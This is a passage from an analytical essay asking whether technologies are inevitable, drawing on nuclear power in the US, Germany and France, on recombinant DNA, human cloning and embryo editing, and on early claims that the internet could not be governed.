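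Utilities had to borrow most of the money to build reactors, and interest added up over a long project. A utility that borrowed $100 million at the start of a ten-year project would owe $179 million at the end at 6 percent interest and $311 million at 12 percent. The rate that American banks charged their best customers reached 12 percent in 1974. In 1970 almost 80 percent of utilities had one of the two highest credit ratings, but by 1981 fewer than a quarter did.

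American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors between 1972 and 1983, over twice the number of coal units they cancelled. They had already spent almost $10 billion at the 26 most expensive sites. None of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978 went into service, and they ordered no more for decades.

### Three Mile Island

Many people date the decline of American nuclear power to 28 March 1979, when the cooling pumps failed at a three-month-old reactor on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its operators misread their instruments and shut off the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. The reactor released some radioactive gas, and the governor urged pregnant women and small children to leave the area. In a poll that Lanouette cites, taken just before the accident, 53 percent of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants and 29 percent were opposed. Afterwards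 opponents became a majority for the first time.

Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power The Decision Makers Speak* (1983), blamed a shift of power to people without expertise. They argued that activists, worried citizens and above all the mass media had taken over decisions that professionals used to make, even though most scientific experts still supported nuclear energy.

The timing suggests that the Three Mile Island accident was not the main cause of the cancellations. Utilities cancelled or indefinitely delayed every reactor they had ordered since 1975, and they placed the last order in 1978, the year before the accident. Lanouette counts 40 cancellations in the four years before the accident, about ten a year, and 61 in the roughly six and a half years after it, a little over nine a year.

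These figures may understate the accident's effect. Fewer projects were left to cancel after 1979, so a steady number of cancellations meant that a larger share of the remaining projects was cancelled each year. The NRC also ordered expensive changes to reactors after the accident. But bank lending rates passed 20 percent in 1980, and it is impossible to say how many of the later projects would have been cancelled with lower interest rates and no accident. Cohen and Lichter's argument has the same difficulty. Protesters and lawsuits did delay some plants, but utilities were also cancelling coal plants, which provoked much less fear.

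### The plant at Wyhl

In the early 1970s the government of Baden-Württemberg, a state in south-western Germany, wanted to industrialise its side of the Upper Rhine. The French and Swiss governments also had plans for the valley. Together the three would have built as many as 17 reactors along 145 kilometres of it, according to Hager's *Protest gegen Atomkraftwerke*. German officials expected electricity demand to grow by 7 percent a year, almost exactly the rate American utilities were projecting.

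The state first chose the town of Breisach for a nuclear plant. Local winegrowers objected, 60,000 people signed a petition, and the government dropped the site in 1972. In 1973 it settled on Wyhl, a village of about 3,000 people to the north.

At a public hearing on the proposed Wyhl nuclear plant in the summer of 1974, residents were supposed to put their objections to the ministries that would decide on the licence. The state premier, Hans Filbinger, and his economics minister both sat on the supervisory board of Badenwerk, the utility that had applied for it. Walter Mossmann, a songwriter and activist who took part in the protests, wrote in *Environmentalists Protest the Construction of a Nuclear Power Plant in Wyhl* (1975) that the chairman switched off the microphones in the hall when the questions became awkward. On the second day, by his account, almost everyone except the officials,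 the industry, the police and the press walked out. Mossmann was a partisan, but the Global Nonviolent Action Database, an archive of protest campaigns at Swarthmore College, also records the walkout, and reports that the protesters carried a coffin inscribed with the question of whether democracy had died.

That August, 21 citizens' groups from both sides of the Rhine formed a joint committee and announced that they would occupy the reactor site at Wyhl and the site of a planned lead factory at Marckolsheim, in France, as soon as building began. They occupied the Marckolsheim site in September. In January 1975, voters in Wyhl approved the sale of the land for the reactor by 55 to 43 percent. Opponents complained that the authorities had sent every household a letter threatening to expropriate the land if the sale was rejected.

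The main events then followed within ten days:

- On 18 February, the day after work started, about 300 local people walked onto the site and stopped the machines. Most were middle-aged farmers and winegrowers, according to the historian Stephen Milder in the Environment & Society Portal.
- On 20 February, police cleared the site with water cannon and arrested 54 people.
- On 23 February, about 30,000 people rallied nearby, and some 2,000 of them took the site back.
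- On 25 February, the French government banned the lead factory at Marckolsheim.
- On 27 February, Filbinger told the state parliament that without the Wyhl plant the first lights in Baden-Württemberg would go out by the end of the decade.

The occupiers stayed until November. They dug a well, put up a round wooden hall for 600 people and ran an adult education college in it, with lectures for and against nuclear power. The police did not evict them a second time because a senior officer refused the order. His refusal ended his career and, according to Rohrmoser's *Performative Formen des Protests*, became public only 25 years later. The occupiers left after the state government agreed to stop building and commission new studies.

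In March 1977 the administrative court in Freiburg ruled that the plant was unlawful because the design lacked protection against the reactor vessel bursting. A higher court in Mannheim reversed the ruling five years later, and 30,000 people demonstrated again. The government could now have built the plant, but it never did. At the end of 1983 Filbinger's successor, Lothar Späth, said there was no longer any hurry, since demand was growing slowly and the state could import electricity from France.

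The opponents had lost in court, but their occupation and lawsuits had delayed the reactor for eight years, during which the forecast that justified it turned out to be wrong. If the utility had started on schedule, the plant would probably have been running by the time Späth could see that the state did not need it.

### What the protesters objected to

By Rohrmoser's dates, protesters had occupied the Wyhl site twice before Filbinger's speech of 27 February, so the speech cannot have caused the revolt. The revolt is sometimes said to have been provoked by the premier's warning that the lights would go out, and the Global Nonviolent Action Database places that warning before the occupation. Filbinger may have said something similar earlier, but the protesters had committed themselves to an occupation in August 1974, and the reason they gave was that the authorities were disregarding their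 rights.

Whether Filbinger's warning proved wrong depends on its wording. In the popular version, he said that the lights would go out without nuclear energy. Nobody tested that claim, because Baden-Württemberg opened other reactors, at Neckarwestheim in 1976 and at Philippsburg by 1980. Rohrmoser's version, that the lights would go out without the plant at Wyhl, was wrong.

The protesters objected to the reactor itself. Winegrowers feared that fog from its cooling towers would damage the grapes, and scientists from Freiburg warned of radiation and a falling water table. A Battelle Institute survey found that three-quarters of the local population opposed the plant. The winegrowers of Breisach had rejected a reactor before the first hearing at Wyhl, so a fairer procedure would probably not have won them over.

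Officials treated the plant as settled while still asking the public for its opinion, and this seems to have drawn in people who might otherwise not have protested. Mossmann wrote that the government had decided the verdict long before the hearing. The Protestant Church supported the opposition largely because the state had excluded the public from its planning. The plant's opponents also fought the lead factory, which had nothing to do with nuclear power or the electricity supply. In both cases they saw distant officials and companies imposing heavy industry on a farming district.

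This is the best evidence of backlash at Wyhl, though it concerns how officials behaved more than what they predicted. The residents had also seen the government give way at Breisach, so they knew that determined local opposition could keep a reactor out. Reactance theory predicts that people will resist when threatened with a loss they can still prevent, and the residents did, although people with vineyards to protect had good reason to resist anyway.

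Visitors from across western Europe tried to repeat the occupation elsewhere and mostly failed. The police were better prepared, and protests at Brokdorf and Grohnde in northern Germany turned violent. The movement was more successful in building institutions. In 1977 veterans of Wyhl founded the Öko-Institut, a research institute in Freiburg, because they had found nearly every expert working for the other side. Its researchers produced a forecast in which West Germany prospered without using any more energy, and a parliamentary commission included it among its official scenarios. Activists from the protests also helped to found the Green Party in 1980. When the nuclear industry tried to build a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, opponents filed 881,000 objections, and the companies abandoned the project in 1989.

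### Progress and runaway technology

Supporters and opponents also competed to define nuclear power. In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani studied American television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns from 1945 onwards. They sorted the material into "packages", each with a central idea, or frame, and its own images and slogans.

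The progress package presents nuclear power as a test of society's commitment to technological development and economic growth. People who use it tend to describe opponents as afraid of change. One of their stock questions is whether we would still be using kerosene lamps if the electric chair had come before the electric light. This package was so dominant in the 1950s and 1960s that a partial meltdown in 1966 at the Fermi reactor, near Detroit, attracted very little national coverage.

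The runaway package presents nuclear power as a force that people have released and can no longer control, like a genie out of its bottle or Frankenstein's monster. People who use it agree with promoters that the technology cannot be stopped, but find this frightening. A promoter who says that nobody can hold back the atom therefore makes half of the runaway argument, and an accident, or the fear of one, completes it. After Three Mile Island, Time magazine put the reactor on its cover with the words "Nuclear Nightmare". Big Think's *Going Nuclear* uses this cover to show how the runaway package spread.

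Fear of a runaway technology does not necessarily lead to protest, because people who believe that nothing can be done may make a grim joke and carry on. Gamson and Modigliani found this fatalism especially in cartoons. Campaigners usually needed a different message. Many argued that the industry and its regulators answered to nobody, an argument that Gamson and Modigliani call "public accountability". Others promoted conservation and solar power or pointed to the cost of nuclear power. All of these arguments make sense only if the public can still choose. At Wyhl, Mossmann complained about a lack of accountability, and activists presented an alternative at a solar exhibition in the next village in 1976.

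Gamson and Modigliani thought that people combine what they see in the news with their own experience and what their friends say, and that journalists in turn respond to the public. They did not conclude that the media changed people's minds. Their study shows that both supporters and opponents of nuclear power could draw on a sense of inevitability, but it can't show how many people turned against nuclear power because of that sense.

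### Why France built its reactors

In March 1974, a few months after oil prices quadrupled, the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced that the state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), would start work on 13 large reactors within two years. France had little oil or gas, and ministers presented nuclear power as the only way to remain independent. EDF's planners also expected electricity demand to double about every ten years. Officials in Stuttgart and Washington were also making much the same case.

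EDF then opened more than fifty reactors in about fifteen years. Nuclear power supplied about half of France's electricity by 1983 and about three-quarters by 1990.

Nuclear power also met protest in France. In 1977 tens of thousands of people marched on the site of a breeder reactor at Creys-Malville, where a police grenade killed a protester. Residents of Plogoff in Brittany fought a planned plant until President Mitterrand cancelled it in 1981. French and German protesters had marched against a reactor at Fessenheim in Alsace in 1971, four years before many of the same people occupied Wyhl, across the Rhine. Fessenheim still opened in 1977. Its builders had started before the movement was strong, an advantage that Badenwerk lacked at Wyhl.

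French institutions probably mattered more than anything French officials said. EDF was a single national company with state backing, so it could borrow cheaply and order the same design repeatedly. The government adopted the programme without a vote in parliament, and French courts rarely stopped a project. In West Germany, states issued the licences and administrative courts could suspend them. In the United States, dozens of private utilities bought different reactor designs, and state commissions decided whether customers would pay for them. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt made this argument in a 1986 comparison of anti-nuclear movements in four countries, finding that protesters had more effect on policy where the political system gave them ways to intervene.

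EDF's forecasters also overestimated demand. By the mid-1980s France had more reactors than it needed, and EDF encouraged electric heating in France and sold surplus electricity abroad. Some went to Baden-Württemberg, where it became one of Späth's reasons for not building Wyhl. The French plan looks farsighted today mainly because the reactors emit almost no carbon dioxide while running, though Messmer wanted them for other reasons.

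In these three countries, claiming that nuclear power was necessary seems to have had little effect by itself. A government that could carry out its plan before the forecast failed got its reactors, and people came to regard the plan as farsighted. Elsewhere, courts, investors or protesters occupying the site could delay construction long enough for the forecast to fail first.

### Regulators who were also promoters

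Confidence in nuclear power shaped its regulation from the start. Congress gave the AEC the jobs of both promoting and regulating nuclear power because it wanted the industry to grow quickly, and placed the agency under a single joint committee shielded from most of the usual political pressures. In 1957 it passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability for a catastrophic accident. Congress would have had little reason to offer this protection if it had thought nuclear power would develop without help.

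By the early 1970s, the AEC's double role as promoter and regulator was damaging its reputation. In 1971 a federal court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the agency had not properly considered the environmental effects of new reactors. At hearings on emergency cooling systems that began the following year, opponents revealed that the AEC's own experts had doubted whether the systems would work. Critics said that an agency could not judge the safety of an industry whose success it had promised.

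In October 1974 Congress abolished the AEC, giving safety regulation to the new NRC and the development of energy technology to another agency. Both promoters and critics of nuclear power could support the change because they expected different things from it. Nixon had asked for it during the oil crisis, partly because he hoped a separate regulator would license reactors faster.

States went further. In 1976, despite the premise that reactors were coming anyway, California's legislators barred approval of new ones until the federal government had found a way to dispose of their waste permanently. The Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in 1983, ruling that a state may decide whether nuclear power makes economic sense, even though only the federal government may regulate its safety. The moratorium remains in force for large conventional plants.

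### The revival

Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Chancellor Friedrich Merz now calls the exit a "serious strategic mistake". Ainsworth (2026), in *Risk to Reward*, a Canadian doctoral dissertation on how people talk about nuclear risk, uses his remark to show how much the language has changed. Politicians who once treated nuclear power as an unacceptable danger increasingly present it as necessary for cutting emissions and securing energy supplies. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out in May 2025, although Taiwan closed its last reactor the same month.

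American support for nuclear power has recovered since the Three Mile Island accident. In 2025 the polling company Gallup found that 61 percent of Americans favoured nuclear energy, close to the highest figure it has recorded. Technology companies have also begun buying nuclear power for their data centres. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner closed in 2019 and plans to restart.

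Construction has recovered much less outside Asia. More than 60 reactors were under construction worldwide in mid-2025, about half of them in China. In the United States, only two reactors begun this century have gone into service, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, at a cost of more than $30 billion. France, which once built reactors faster than any other country, connected its newest one, at Flamanville, to the grid in December 2024, twelve years behind schedule.

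In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and set a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 GW to 400 GW by 2050. The 400 GW target is less than half the lowest figure the AEC forecast for 2000.

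## Genetic engineering, human cloning and embryo editing since 1974

The claim that nobody can restrain a technology sounds more plausible for genetic engineering than for nuclear power, because a small team can do genetic engineering in an ordinary laboratory, while a government or a bank can stop a reactor by refusing a site or a loan. Yet biologists paused some experiments on bacteria in 1974, nobody has credibly reported cloning a human being, and only one scientist has announced the birth of genetically edited children.

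### The pause of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genes from one organism to DNA from another. They can put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply and may produce a useful protein from it, such as human insulin.

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg joined DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He planned to insert the result into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but held back for fear that the altered bacteria might spread to people, according to *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018). A year later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen put foreign genes into E. coli by a method that many other laboratories could copy.

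In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, published a letter in Science. They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new antibiotic resistance or genes from animal viruses. They could not compel anyone, and they admitted that the dangers were only potential and that some worthwhile experiments might never be done. As far as historians know, every laboratory complied.

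About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide what should follow the pause. Watson and another Nobel laureate, Joshua Lederberg, opposed strict rules, and Lederberg feared that recommendations would harden into law. On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be sued if someone fell ill. The next day nearly everyone agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that increased with the estimated risk, such as sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed to postpone the most dangerous experiments, such as copying genes from highly infectious microbes. The organisers therefore believed that scientists could stop particular experiments, but they never proposed to stop the field.

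In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these precautions into conditions for its grants. It ranked laboratories from P1, an ordinary lab, to P4, the kind used for the deadliest germs.

The guidelines affected the race to make human insulin. A Harvard team wanted to copy the human gene, which required a P4 laboratory, and in 1978 it had to borrow one at Porton Down, a British military site. The experiment failed. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, built the gene from chemicals. The guidelines restricted this method much less, and they did not bind private companies. Genentech succeeded in 1978, and American regulators approved its insulin in 1982, eight years after the pause began.

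### Responsible restraint, or a decision made in private

Berg wrote in Nature in 2008 that the scientists earned the public's trust by admitting the risks and letting journalists attend. Much of the record supports him. The scientists stopped before anyone was hurt, even though this set back their own careers somewhat, and they relaxed the precautions only after tests suggested that the weakened bacteria were safe.

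Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium: "They were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Almost everyone who voted at Asilomar wanted the research to continue. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, although altering human genes would cause far more dispute in later decades than the risk of bacteria escaping.

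Both accounts can be true. The scientists seem to have been careful about laboratory accidents, the danger they understood best, while deciding for everyone else which other dangers were worth discussing.

### The dispute in Cambridge

People outside science joined the debate in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a P3 laboratory. Some Harvard biologists objected, including Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald, and a local newspaper reported the dispute. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, a longstanding critic of the university, called a public hearing for 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines. In July the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend P3 and P4 work for three months, and it later extended the request.

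The city then appointed a review board of residents, including a nun who worked as a nurse and a former mayor who sold heating oil. They spent about 100 hours on testimony and discussion. In January 1977 they recommended unanimously that the research go ahead, with somewhat stricter safeguards than the NIH required. In February the council passed an ordinance that adopted these recommendations and also prohibited P4 work in the city. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

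Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter, which he thought had frightened people about imaginary dangers. The letter did draw attention to experiments that few people outside biology had heard of. But the first Cambridge hearing came nearly two years later, and the dispute arose more immediately from the placing of a laboratory in a crowded city and from experts contradicting one another in public.

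The alarm over recombinant DNA did not last. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on it in the late 1970s and passed none, partly because scientists lobbied against them. Mohorčich finds that the early critics' worries did not show up in polls of the American public through the mid-1990s, before modified food crops were common. There is no comparable country where scientists continued without a pause, so nobody can say whether the public would have been calmer without one.

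The Cambridge review board could have recommended a ban, whereas German officials treated the reactor at Wyhl as settled before they heard from residents. Having a real say may have made the people of Cambridge easier to reassure, although a laboratory also affected its neighbours much less than a power station would have.

### Human cloning after Dolly

Scientists in Edinburgh announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. Within weeks, President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked privately funded scientists to hold off too.

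Richard Seed, a physicist whose earlier biotechnology business had failed, declared around the start of 1998 that he would clone a person before legislators could ban it. "Cloning is inevitable," he wrote in WIRED magazine that March. "If I don't do it, someone else will." The political scientist David Karpf quotes the essay in a study of back issues of WIRED. The magazine promoted human cloning between 1997 and 2002.

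Seed's announcement seems to have hastened regulation. In a radio address that January, Clinton described the news of a scientist's plan to clone a human as profoundly troubling and urged Congress to pass a ban. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said the same month that nobody could attempt human cloning without its permission. Nineteen European countries also signed a protocol against human cloning that month, although they had negotiated it before Seed spoke.

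Congress has never banned the cloning of babies. The House voted for a ban in 2001 and again in 2003, but senators could not agree on whether to outlaw cloning embryos for research too. Some American states have their own laws. Britain banned the cloning of babies in 2001, as did many other countries around that time.

Meanwhile the predictions became more specific. In February 2001 WIRED said on its cover that someone would clone a human within 12 months. The president of Infigen, which held patents on animal cloning, told the magazine that somebody had probably already done it because it was "too bloody easy". In December 2002 a company linked to the Raëlians, a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl, but never produced the child or any evidence.

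### Why nobody has cloned a person

Law cannot be the whole explanation, because for several years determined cloners could have found a country without a ban. Revulsion was widespread, with almost nine in ten Americans telling Gallup in 2001 that cloning humans was morally wrong. But a few rich customers would have needed only a few willing scientists, and WIRED had found people who claimed to be such customers and others who claimed to be such scientists.

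Demand for human cloning was probably small. Most infertile couples can have children by other means, and a clone of a dead child would be a different person with the same genes. But some demand exists, since people pay tens of thousands of dollars to clone a pet.

The biology was a more serious obstacle. The Edinburgh team needed 277 attempts to produce Dolly. Chinese scientists first cloned monkeys by the same method in 2018, more than twenty years later. When they used cells from adult monkeys, as anyone copying a living person would have to, they placed embryos in 42 surrogates. Twenty-two became pregnant, and two gave birth to live infants, both of which soon died. The team was more successful with cells from a fetus, which produced two healthy monkeys from 21 surrogates.

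These failures made law and revulsion much more effective. A lone rebel was unlikely to clone a human, because the attempt would have required a supply of human eggs, dozens of women willing to risk miscarriage or a dying baby, and a skilled team. The institutions that might have managed it refused to try. Karpf argues that a university team would have had to deceive its ethics board and falsify its records, and that every member would have risked dismissal for an experiment likely to fail. He adds that private investors accept known risks but seldom pay for basic science with an unknown outcome.

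If cloning had worked as easily in people as IVF does, disapproval alone might not have stopped it. Embryo editing has been close to a test of this.

### He Jiankui

CRISPR, introduced in 2012, is a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place so that scientists can alter a gene there. Doctors already use it on patients' blood or liver cells, and patients don't pass those changes on to their children. Editing an early embryo is called heritable editing because the changes can reach every cell of the future child, including eggs or sperm, so the child's descendants may inherit them.

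In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics already had safer ways to keep a father from infecting his children. The edits differed from the natural mutation that protects some people, and nobody knew whether they would protect the girls. A third edited child was born in 2019.

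He Jiankui presented the work at a summit in Hong Kong. The National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019) records that the summit's organisers condemned it. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. In 2021 China made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo.

He Jiankui's case is the best evidence for the claim that somebody will always go ahead. Embryo editing fits into ordinary IVF without requiring dozens of surrogates, and a small team did it within six years of the first use of CRISPR in human cells. But no wave of imitators followed. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for deaf couples, but Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and he has not reported a pregnancy.

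### The companies of 2025 and 2026

Investors took up the idea in 2025. That August, the entrepreneur Cathy Tie launched Manhattan Project, named after the programme that built the atomic bomb. NPR (2025) described it as the first company to announce that it would try to create gene-edited babies. The company, renamed Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. A competitor, Preventive, has raised $30 million. According to Fortune (2025), its investors include Brian Armstrong, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's chief executive.

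Tie, who was once married to He Jiankui, uses Seed's argument. In *There is no way to stop this*, Kleeman's (2026) profile of her for the Guardian, she says that stopping the research would only drive bad actors to do it in secret, so it is better done openly. National Review's *Do We Have the Will (or Desire) to Prevent Biotechnological Anarchy?* (2026), an opinion piece opposed to embryo editing, quotes the profile at length. He Jiankui has also called designer babies "inevitable".

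Tie's plans fit badly with this claim. She told the Guardian that entrepreneurs must demonstrate the benefits so that regulators may soften their position. Origin Genomics promises to operate only in the United States, where starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is illegal. Her previous company campaigned to change that law. If the law could not stop embryo editing, she would have much less reason to seek its repeal.

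The American restriction is a short clause in the annual law that funds the FDA. It bars the agency from spending money to review any trial that involves a heritable change to an embryo, and no trial can legally begin without a review. The House proposed the clause in June 2015 (Reardon, 2015, *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing*), and Congress has renewed it every year since. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* reports that the House's fiscal 2027 bill keeps it.

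Companies may try to get round the clause. A critical report by the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group, says Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use unapproved treatments (*Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*). Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates. The American clause also blocks three-person IVF, which uses a donor's egg to avoid certain inherited diseases, but in late 2026 the medical news site STAT found clinics already selling it routinely in countries with few rules.

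The technology is improving but remains unsafe. An edit may reach only some of an embryo's cells, and a clinic can test only a few of them without destroying the embryo, so a clean test does not prove that the rest are sound. Estimates of when editing might be ready vary widely. A company founder quoted in Undark said in June 2025 that a well-funded team could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, said that month that clinical use was three to five years away. Three professional societies for gene and cell therapy thought that studying the risks properly would take much more than a decade.

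Few couples need embryo editing to avoid passing on a disease, because most can have their IVF embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Undark cites a 2019 estimate, covering 19 disorders, that fewer than a dozen American births a year are to couples whose embryos would all be affected. A company that wanted a large market would probably have to sell edits for other traits, such as height or intelligence. Many genes, each with a small effect, influence both.

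### Calls for another moratorium

After He Jiankui's announcement, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, proposed a new pause. *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing* (Reints, 2019) reports that the group wanted governments to declare publicly that they would allow no clinical use for about five years. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter with Berg, thought a moratorium was too rigid. Governments did not jointly adopt the proposal, though many already had their own laws.

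In May 2025 the three gene and cell therapy societies called for a ten-year global moratorium (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated the call in November, after reports about the new companies, and rejected the claim that the technology was ready. Their members develop gene therapies for existing patients, so they have both expertise and a commercial reason to fear a scandal. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, Knoepfler (2026) asked for a temporary moratorium after scientists at Columbia University reported progress with base editing, a more precise form of CRISPR.

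By late 2026 no government had approved heritable editing for a pregnancy, and no company had announced such a pregnancy. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that Origin Genomics was still trying to prove that the benefits would outweigh the risks.

### Whether rules can only follow research

People on both sides often assume that scientists discover what is possible and lawmakers then catch up. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies science and technology at Arizona State University, traces this assumption partly to Asilomar. In a 2015 essay on the meeting's legacy, he argued that it left scientists to decide which risks were real and when the public should begin to discuss them. Citizens could then adapt to a technology but had little chance to ask whether they wanted it.

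Hurlbut later interviewed He Jiankui at length and disputed that he was simply a rogue. By Hurlbut's account, in MIT Technology Review in 2021, He Jiankui had picked up the belief from senior scientists that breakthroughs come from people who go first, and he expected the public to accept edited babies as it had accepted IVF. If so, a belief in inevitable progress helped bring about the first edited babies. However, the evidence is largely He Jiankui's explanation of his own conduct, and ambition alone would have been reason enough for him to act.

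Legal history also contradicts the assumption. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty that prohibits heritable changes to the human genome, dates from 1997, fifteen years before CRISPR gene editing. According to the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, 29 countries have ratified it. The American clause was adopted three years before the twins were born.

There is still a reasonable case for waiting. Undark describes the Collingridge dilemma, named after the scholar David Collingridge, in which a new technology is easy to control only before anyone knows enough to control it well. By the time its effects are clear, people depend on it and controlling it is hard. A law written too early may forbid something harmless. A temporary ban is one answer because it keeps the choice open while people learn more. Hurlbut told Undark that the American clause had "held a line" in this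 way, though he thought scientists were losing interest in the discussion it was meant to allow.

He also expects many parents would edit their children reluctantly. Once some families had bought an advantage, others might feel that a responsible parent had to do the same. This applies Dafoe's argument about competition between states to families, and it is a reason to decide before the first clinics open.

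### What a delay does not prove

Almost thirty years without a human clone is strong evidence against the prediction that one was imminent, but much weaker evidence against the prediction that it would happen eventually. Even if the chance of a first human clone had been 2 percent every year since 1997, it would still have been more likely than not that there would be none by 2026.

A delay also does not prove that a rule caused it. National Review complains that scientists readily agree to give up what they cannot yet do, and cites the old limit of 14 days on growing human embryos in the laboratory. For decades nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. Scientists came close in 2016, and in 2021 the main international society of stem cell researchers dropped its absolute ban on going further. The article is wrong that no limits remain, since Britain and several other countries still have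 the 14-day limit in law. But its complaint applies to cloning, where the ban coincided with technical failures. It applies less well to the pause of 1974, because Boyer and Cohen's method already worked and other laboratories were eager to use it.

A successful delay does not show that waiting was right. The people who gave up experiments in 1974 lost months of work, and a long ban on embryo editing may deprive a few couples of the chance to have a healthy child who is genetically theirs. Congress has to weigh such losses every year, because the American clause expires unless it is renewed. In 2019 the House's draft spending bill left the clause out, and a committee put it back by voice vote, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019).

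## The internet: from claims that it could not be governed to new regulation

Predictions that the internet would spread everywhere came true, unlike predictions made in the same years, and often in the same magazine, that somebody would soon clone a person. *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a 1998 US Department of Commerce report by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, put the number of Americans using the internet at fewer than 5 million in 1993 and as many as 62 million in 1997. Some experts expected a billion users worldwide by 2005, which was about right. Roughly three-quarters of the world's people are now online.

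Promoters of the internet also made predictions that failed, including one that governments could not control it and one about demand for fibre-optic cable. Legislators and investors acted on these predictions before anyone knew whether they were right.

### Barlow, Negroponte and Grove

Nicholas Negroponte, a founder of the MIT Media Lab and a columnist for WIRED, wrote in 1993 that there was no way to limit "the freedom of bit radiation", a remark collected in Elon University's *More from Nicholas Negroponte*. In 1995 he wrote that the digital age, like a force of nature, "cannot be denied or stopped". In a 1998 statement that Karpf quotes, Andy Grove of the chipmaker Intel called technological change and its effects inevitable and added, "Stopping them is not an option." He thought that if a regulated industry refused to do something, a new and unregulated one would do it.

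John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, made the strongest claim that the internet could not be governed. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told the world's governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." He described cyberspace as an act of nature that grew by itself. He said seven countries, including China and the United States, were putting up guard posts on its frontiers, but predicted that these would work only briefly.

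These writers treated three claims as one: that the network would spread, that it would be open and commercial, and that governments could not control what people did on it. The first had the strongest support. Each new user made the network more useful to the others, and the price of a given amount of computing power fell by more than 98 percent between 1991 and 1997.

The network's form was less certain. France already had Minitel, a successful online service run by the state telephone company. American cable and telephone companies were planning interactive television services that would have let them choose what customers could see. The American government paid for the internet's main long-distance network until the mid-1990s and restricted commercial traffic on it. The internet became commercial partly because officials decided that it should and turned long-distance service over to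 private companies.

Networks that used the same basic technology could differ greatly in how much anonymity they allowed. In *The Laws of Cyberspace*, Lessig (1998) compared two universities where he had taught law. At Chicago, anyone could plug in a computer and use the internet anonymously, because the provost, a scholar of free speech, had told the technicians to allow it. Harvard required people to register their machines and could trace what they did.

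Lessig disputed the belief that nobody could regulate the internet. He argued that four things restrain people's behaviour: laws, social norms, prices and "architecture", the physical or technical setting. For example, a child can't easily pass for an adult in a shop, so a law against selling pornography to children mostly works. On the internet of 1995, nobody could tell who was a child, but programmers had made it that way and governments could press them to change it. Lessig warned that the internet might become the most heavily regulated space in history.

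### American policy in the 1990s

Barlow was protesting against the Telecommunications Act, which President Clinton signed on 8 February 1996. One part, the Communications Decency Act, made it a crime to show children indecent material online. Another provision, known as Section 230 (U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*), gave internet companies a legal protection they still rely on.

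Section 230 bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Someone falsely accused in a post can generally sue the person who wrote it but not the site. The site can also remove posts without losing this protection. Congress passed the law in response to a 1995 ruling in which a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's post, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards.

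Section 230 also made it national policy to keep the internet's free market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Congress justified this by pointing out that the internet had flourished with little regulation. It did not suggest that regulation was impossible, and it left federal criminal law and copyright law in force online.

In July 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which said that private companies should lead and that governments should avoid new taxes and unnecessary rules. One reason it gave was that technology was changing so fast that rules would probably be out of date before they took effect, which came close to a claim of inevitability. Clinton issued a directive telling the heads of federal agencies to follow the framework's principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997).

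But the administration also wrote that governments could have "a profound effect" on online trade, good or bad. It wanted to stop foreign taxes, licences and limits on content from becoming established.

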